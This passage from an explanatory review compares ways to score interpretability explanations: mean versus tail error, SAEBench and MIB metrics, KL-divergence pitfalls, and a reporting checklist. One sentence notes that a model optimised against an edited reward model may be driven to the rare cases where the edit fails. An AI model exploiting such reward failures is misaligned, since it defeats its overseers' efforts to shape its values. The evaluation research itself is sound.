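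Even on the ordinary score, the small circuit gives "her" a much higher probability than the model does, so it can't fully explain the model's prediction. According to the researchers, it leaves out the pieces that favour other words and the pieces that suppress them. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they conclude that the result casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, since those methods use random ablation or remove as much as possible.

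The conclusion may be too strong. The adversary attacked the circuit on a single prompt, a kind of attack the researchers call too strict. The comparison also favours the larger circuit, because its training used the same kind of attack as the final test. An attack that used the same set of values across many prompts about princesses, queens and ladies would be a fairer test of whether the six pieces miss something systematic.

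It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival form of parameter decomposition, reports that the adversarial method's results become uninterpretable in models with more than four layers and are poorly suited to editing those models.

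## Which metric fits which purpose, and how should its value be read?

Suppose a researcher tests two explanations of one network on the same 1,000 inputs. Explanation A has an error of 0.2 nats on 990 of them and 9 nats on the other 10. Explanation B has an error of 0.6 nats on every input.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.288 | 0.6 |
| 95th percentile | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 99th percentile | 0.2 | 0.6 |
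| 99.9th percentile | 9 | 0.6 |
| Tail mean, worst 1% | 9 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 9 | 0.6 |
| Failure rate above 0.5 nats | 1% | 100% |
| Failure rate above 1 nat | 1% | 0% |

A has a lower mean error and lower 95th and 99th percentiles, while B has a lower 99.9th percentile, tail mean and maximum. Either can have the lower failure rate, depending on the threshold.

If the model is nearly certain of its answers, A gives the model's answer a probability of about 82% on most inputs and about 0.01% on the other ten. B gives it about 55% on every input. That leaves at most about 45% for any other answer, so B always picks the model's answer, while A almost certainly picks a different one on ten inputs. Yet A's mean error is less than half of B's, and it would still be lower if 45 inputs failed instead of ten.

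### Four purposes

The mean or the median is enough to describe typical behaviour, and A is the better explanation for that purpose. Someone who wants to know how the network usually gets its answer loses little by ignoring ten inputs in 1,000.

A measure used to compare circuits also has to be stable enough that chance doesn't decide which circuit scores best. Experience with sparse autoencoders suggests that the average has an advantage here. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six evaluations from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard benchmark, which Chanin helped create. Each evaluation was run five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether different concepts depend on different features, averaged 0.094 with 50 features switched off, and two single runs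 had to differ by 0.083 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Plain mean squared error separated the autoencoders more clearly than any other score Chanin tracked during training.

A tail measure is likely to be noisier than a mean because it rests on fewer cases. In a new sample of 1,000 inputs, A might fail on five instead of ten, which would lower its worst-1% tail mean from 9 to 4.6. B would still score much better than A, but two circuits with similar scores could swap ranks. The tail mean changes gradually with the number of failures, whereas A's 99th percentile jumps from 0.2 to 9 if an eleventh input fails. It is therefore reasonable to compare circuits on both the mean and a tail mean, using the same inputs and patches for each circuit.

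For finding missing components, A is the more useful explanation despite its larger maximum error. Its ten failures may share a feature, such as a word or a sentence pattern, which would suggest where to look. B's constant error gives no such clue. The list of worst inputs therefore matters more here than any single number. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose using tail measures inside automated circuit discovery, but leave that for future work. They also point out that their IOI prompts contain only eight objects, so the circuit could be much worse on untested objects.

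A safety claim needs a limit on failures, either a failure rate with a confidence limit or, where a verifier can compute one, a certified bound. B is better by this standard if an error of 0.6 nats is tolerable. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of researchers who edit a reward model, the network that scores another model's outputs during training, to bring it closer to human values. Optimizing the other model for a high score may lead it to exactly the cases where the edit fails, however rare they were in the test data.

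Barez and colleagues add that a safety claim should state how much of the model the researchers examined. For example, they recommend that researchers report finding no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that none exists.

### How bad or how often?

The same choice between a maximum and a failure rate arises for attribution maps, an older kind of explanation that marks the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. A tiny change to the image can alter the map completely while the classification stays the same. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SAFARI*, measured this risk in two ways. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates its best candidates, to search nearby images for the map that differed most from the original. They also estimated how often a random nearby image has a map whose correlation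 with the original falls below 0.4. Such failures are rare, so they broke each one into a chain of more common events, as Parulekar and Liu later did for language models.

The table shows some of their results, averaged over 100 images. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The probabilities come from averages of logarithms, so they are geometric means.

| Network | Lowest correlation found | Probability of a correlation below 0.4 |
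|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.06 | 2 in 100 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.02 | 8 in a billion |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 0.08 | 4 in 10 billion |
| CelebA, with a gradient penalty | 0.06 | 3 × 10⁻³¹ |

The worst maps are about equally bad in all four networks, since a correlation near zero means the map has changed almost completely, but the probability of failure differs greatly. The range of allowed changes varies between datasets, so the two CelebA rows make the fairest comparison. A training penalty on how sharply the network's output responds to the pixels made the worst case slightly worse but failures around 10²¹ times rarer.

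The second CelebA network's low failure rate does not show that it is safe. The genetic algorithm had a population of 1,000 and ran for 500 rounds, so it tried roughly 500,000 images per search and found failures that random sampling would practically never produce. The failure rate is more relevant when inputs vary by accident, but when someone is searching for failures, a tiny failure rate offers little protection and the largest error a search can find is more relevant. The two measures can also agree. When Huang, Zhao and colleagues compared attribution methods on MNIST, the same two methods did best on both measures for this kind of failure.

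The worst-case error should be taken seriously when the input set contains only cases the explanation should cover. Otherwise, the worst input may be one nobody would ever meet. That objection is justified for some tests, such as an attack on a box of activations that no sentence produces, but it has much less force against the IOI results, where the worst inputs were ordinary sentences about kisses and basketballs.

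Another weakness of a maximum is that it rests on a single case and tends to grow with the sample. Testing A on 50 random inputs gives a 39% chance of seeing an error of 9, and testing it on 500 gives a 99% chance. The maximum also depends on the search method. With 500,000 samples each on CelebA, the largest squared difference between maps was 0.013 using random sampling and 3.204 using the genetic algorithm. A maximum is therefore a poor basis for ranking explanations unless the search effort was the same, but one confirmed counterexample is enough to reject a claim that an explanation holds on every input.

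### Does an explanation have to reproduce noise?

Some interpretability researchers object to scoring an explanation by KL divergence at all. A network's components interfere with each other in ways that look like random noise, and an explanation that leaves the noise out will have an error on every input. But we may learn nothing from the noise about whether the network's main mechanism will work on new data. If the aim is to explain why the model does well on average, the explanation shouldn't have to reproduce the noise.

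Others reply that anything that changes the output is part of the computation, even if its effects cancel out on average. A rule that fires on a few inputs without helping much might be essential on a different set of inputs. Leftover memorization that is harmless now might cause mistakes later. An explanation that ignores both could lead to wrong predictions about how the model will generalize.

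Both sides have a point, but the size of the error can often settle whether small noise is to blame. Suppose that leaving out the noise changes every logit by at most c in either direction. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, then gives

KL ≤ c² / 2.

Interference noise of up to 1 logit can cause an error of at most 0.5 nats, and noise of up to 2 logits at most 2 nats. The worst matched error for the IOI circuit was 8.83 nats, which requires some logits to be off by more than 4. In the IOI prompts that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list with mixed patches, the model's top token leads the second by only 3.6 to 5.4 logits. An error of 8.83 nats therefore can't come from noise that is small compared with that lead.

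The noise objection therefore applies more to the mean than to the tail. Noise of about one logit could account for almost all of B's 0.6 nats on every input, but not for A's ten errors of 9 nats. Large errors can still occur when an adversary chooses ablation values that make many small effects add up, but that is an argument about the choice of ablation.

KL divergence also doesn't track the top answer very well. The greater-than circuit had an error of up to 5.31 nats on the listed pairs and still ranked the same ending first as the model did. But if the model gives two names probabilities of 51% and 49% and the explanation swaps those probabilities, the top answer flips at an error of only 0.0008 nats. Evaluators should report how often the top answer changes if that is what they care about, or the divergence if they care about the whole distribution. Both can be computed from the same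 runs, so reporting both takes little extra work.

### Larger circuits and smaller errors

A circuit that includes the whole model has no error but explains nothing. Any error measure, whether a mean or a maximum, can improve just because the circuit has grown. Karvonen and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for sparse autoencoders. With an unlimited dictionary, an autoencoder could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature at a time, while explaining little about the model.

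The simplest answer is to compare only circuits of the same size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead score each method over many sizes. The method has to supply ten circuits, which contain between 0.1% and 100% of the model. For each of them, they compute a recovery score f from logit differences, with the fully ablated model at 0 and the intact model at 1. With k for the share of the model's connections in the circuit, the benchmark's two metrics are

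CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

CPR is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and the ideal value of 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help a model with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance.

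*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can give a method a bad score for being accurate. If a method correctly identifies components with a strong negative effect, it will add them to its circuits early, which lowers f and raises CMD.

A second difficulty is that the formula gives little weight to the circuits that are easiest to understand, because those with up to 1% of the connections take up only 1% of the range of k. Suppose one method's circuits recover nothing up to that size and everything from 2% onward. Its CMD, calculated at the benchmark's ten sizes, is about 0.014. A second method recovers 90% at every size up to half the model, and everything at full size. Its CMD is about 0.075, more than five times worse, although its small circuits are far better. Anyone who wants a small explanation should therefore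 look at the curve as well as the area under it. The same kind of curve would work for the tail, with the worst-1% tail mean in place of f.

### What to compare a score with

An error of 3 nats means little by itself. Three comparisons help to show whether it is large.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a proposed circuit with random circuits of the same size in tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The evaluator should calculate the same summary for each circuit, so that a 99th percentile is compared with other 99th percentiles. If the proposed circuit were no better than a random one, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random circuits. A circuit with a tenth of the mean error of random circuits but nearly the same 99.9th percentile would explain the ordinary cases but almost nothing about the rare ones.

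Random circuits are a weak baseline because a small random set of connections may not contain a complete path from input to output. Slightly edited versions of the proposed circuit, like those Geng and colleagues made, are a stronger baseline. Simple baselines can also reveal a bad metric. Chanin found that two SAEBench scores, computed with 500 features switched off, got worse as the autoencoders trained, which, if taken literally, would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

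Another comparison is with how much the model's own output changes. Under resample ablation, a circuit with no connections at all gives the model's output on the patch input. Its error is therefore

KL(M(clean input) ‖ M(patch input)),

which shows how large the error is when the circuit does nothing. An error of 3 nats is a good result if this value is 12 and no result at all if it is 3. This value is especially high for the late years that gave the greater-than circuit its largest errors. It is better to report the two values side by side than to divide one by the other, since a ratio would bring back the problem of near-zero denominators.

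For a paraphrase test, the corresponding baseline is how much the model's own output changed with the wording.

The last comparison is with the effect on behaviour, which is especially important for errors measured inside the model. SAEBench measures the effect with the "loss recovered" score,

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the model's ordinary cross-entropy loss, H* is its loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.2 and 12 nats. The score is 8.8/9, or 98%, which sounds excellent. If mean ablation raises the loss only to 5, and the evaluator uses that as the baseline, the same reconstruction scores 1.8/2, or 90%. In both cases the reconstruction costs 0.2 nats per token on average, so it is best to state that cost directly.

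Very small errors may only reflect rounding. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested PyTorch's KL functions on 8.5 million inputs. In single precision, only 0.1% of the values from the standard formulas were off by 1% or more when the true divergence was between 0.1 and 1, but more than 85% were when it was near 10⁻⁷. In half precision, more than 85% were off by that much when the true divergence was near 10⁻³.

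The rounding problem does not affect the large errors in this section, because it comes from subtracting nearly equal numbers. But many discovery methods rank connections by the tiny change in KL divergence that each one causes. Yang and colleagues found that the problem affected 19% to 59% of such scores in GPT-2 models. A faulty ranking could leave a needed connection out of a circuit before anyone measures the circuit's worst-case error.

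### What the benchmarks report

The field's main benchmarks don't include tail measures. The two MIB metrics combine results across circuit sizes and don't single out the worst inputs. If f comes from logit differences averaged over prompts, overshoots and undershoots can still cancel. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a public competition to locate circuits, uses the same two metrics. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness as an expected value, which is an average.

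SAEBench has eight metrics, and none of them is a percentile, a tail mean or a maximum over inputs. Its feature absorption metric is the closest to a worst-case metric, because it measures systematic exceptions. For example, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, which other features cover instead. But this metric is designed to detect one known kind of failure, so it won't reveal an unexpected one.

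The framework in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is broader, with separate scores for attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to humans. Most of these are averages over inputs. One of them, behavioural coverage, is the share of inputs on which ablating the identified components changes the model's performance by at least some threshold. This is not a failure rate, because ablating the IOI heads might change performance enough on every prompt to give 100% coverage, even if the circuit alone names the wrong person on some of them. The score for hyperparameter sensitivity takes a maximum over the method's settings, not over inputs. The survey also gives the useful advice to discuss failure cases and examine inputs with poor coverage, but it doesn't quantify either.

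Adding a tail measure to MIB would take little computation, since the benchmark already runs its circuits on every prompt. Its IOI dataset has 40,000 prompts, and its private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data, so it would catch some of the failures that a fixed list of eight objects hides. Other tasks have too few prompts for a reliable tail measure. One of the multiple-choice tasks has only 260 across all splits, and even the largest error in a random sample of that size has only a 93% chance of reaching the true 99th percentile.

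MIB also fixes which counterfactual inputs go with each prompt. This makes scores comparable between research groups, but a tail measure would then cover only those pairings. It could easily have missed the worst docstring errors, which came mostly from one unlucky patch.

### A reporting checklist

The tables that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso published are a good model, because they show the mean, the quartiles, four high percentiles and the maximum together. A complete report of an explanation's error would:

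- Define the inputs, and say who or what could choose them in practice.
- State the ablation method, how clean and patch inputs are paired, and whether the ablation covers connections or whole components.
- Name the distance measure, including the order of the two distributions for KL divergence.
- Give the size of the explanation, or a curve of error against size.
- Report the mean, at least one tail measure and the maximum, with the number of independent cases behind them.
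- Say whether the maximum comes from random sampling, a search or a proof, and how much computation went into it.
- Add a failure rate with its confidence limit, using a threshold chosen before the test, and the share of inputs on which the top answer changes.
- Show the same numbers for random explanations of equal size, and the model's own change between clean and patch inputs.
- Print the worst cases in full, with the outputs of both the model and the explanation.
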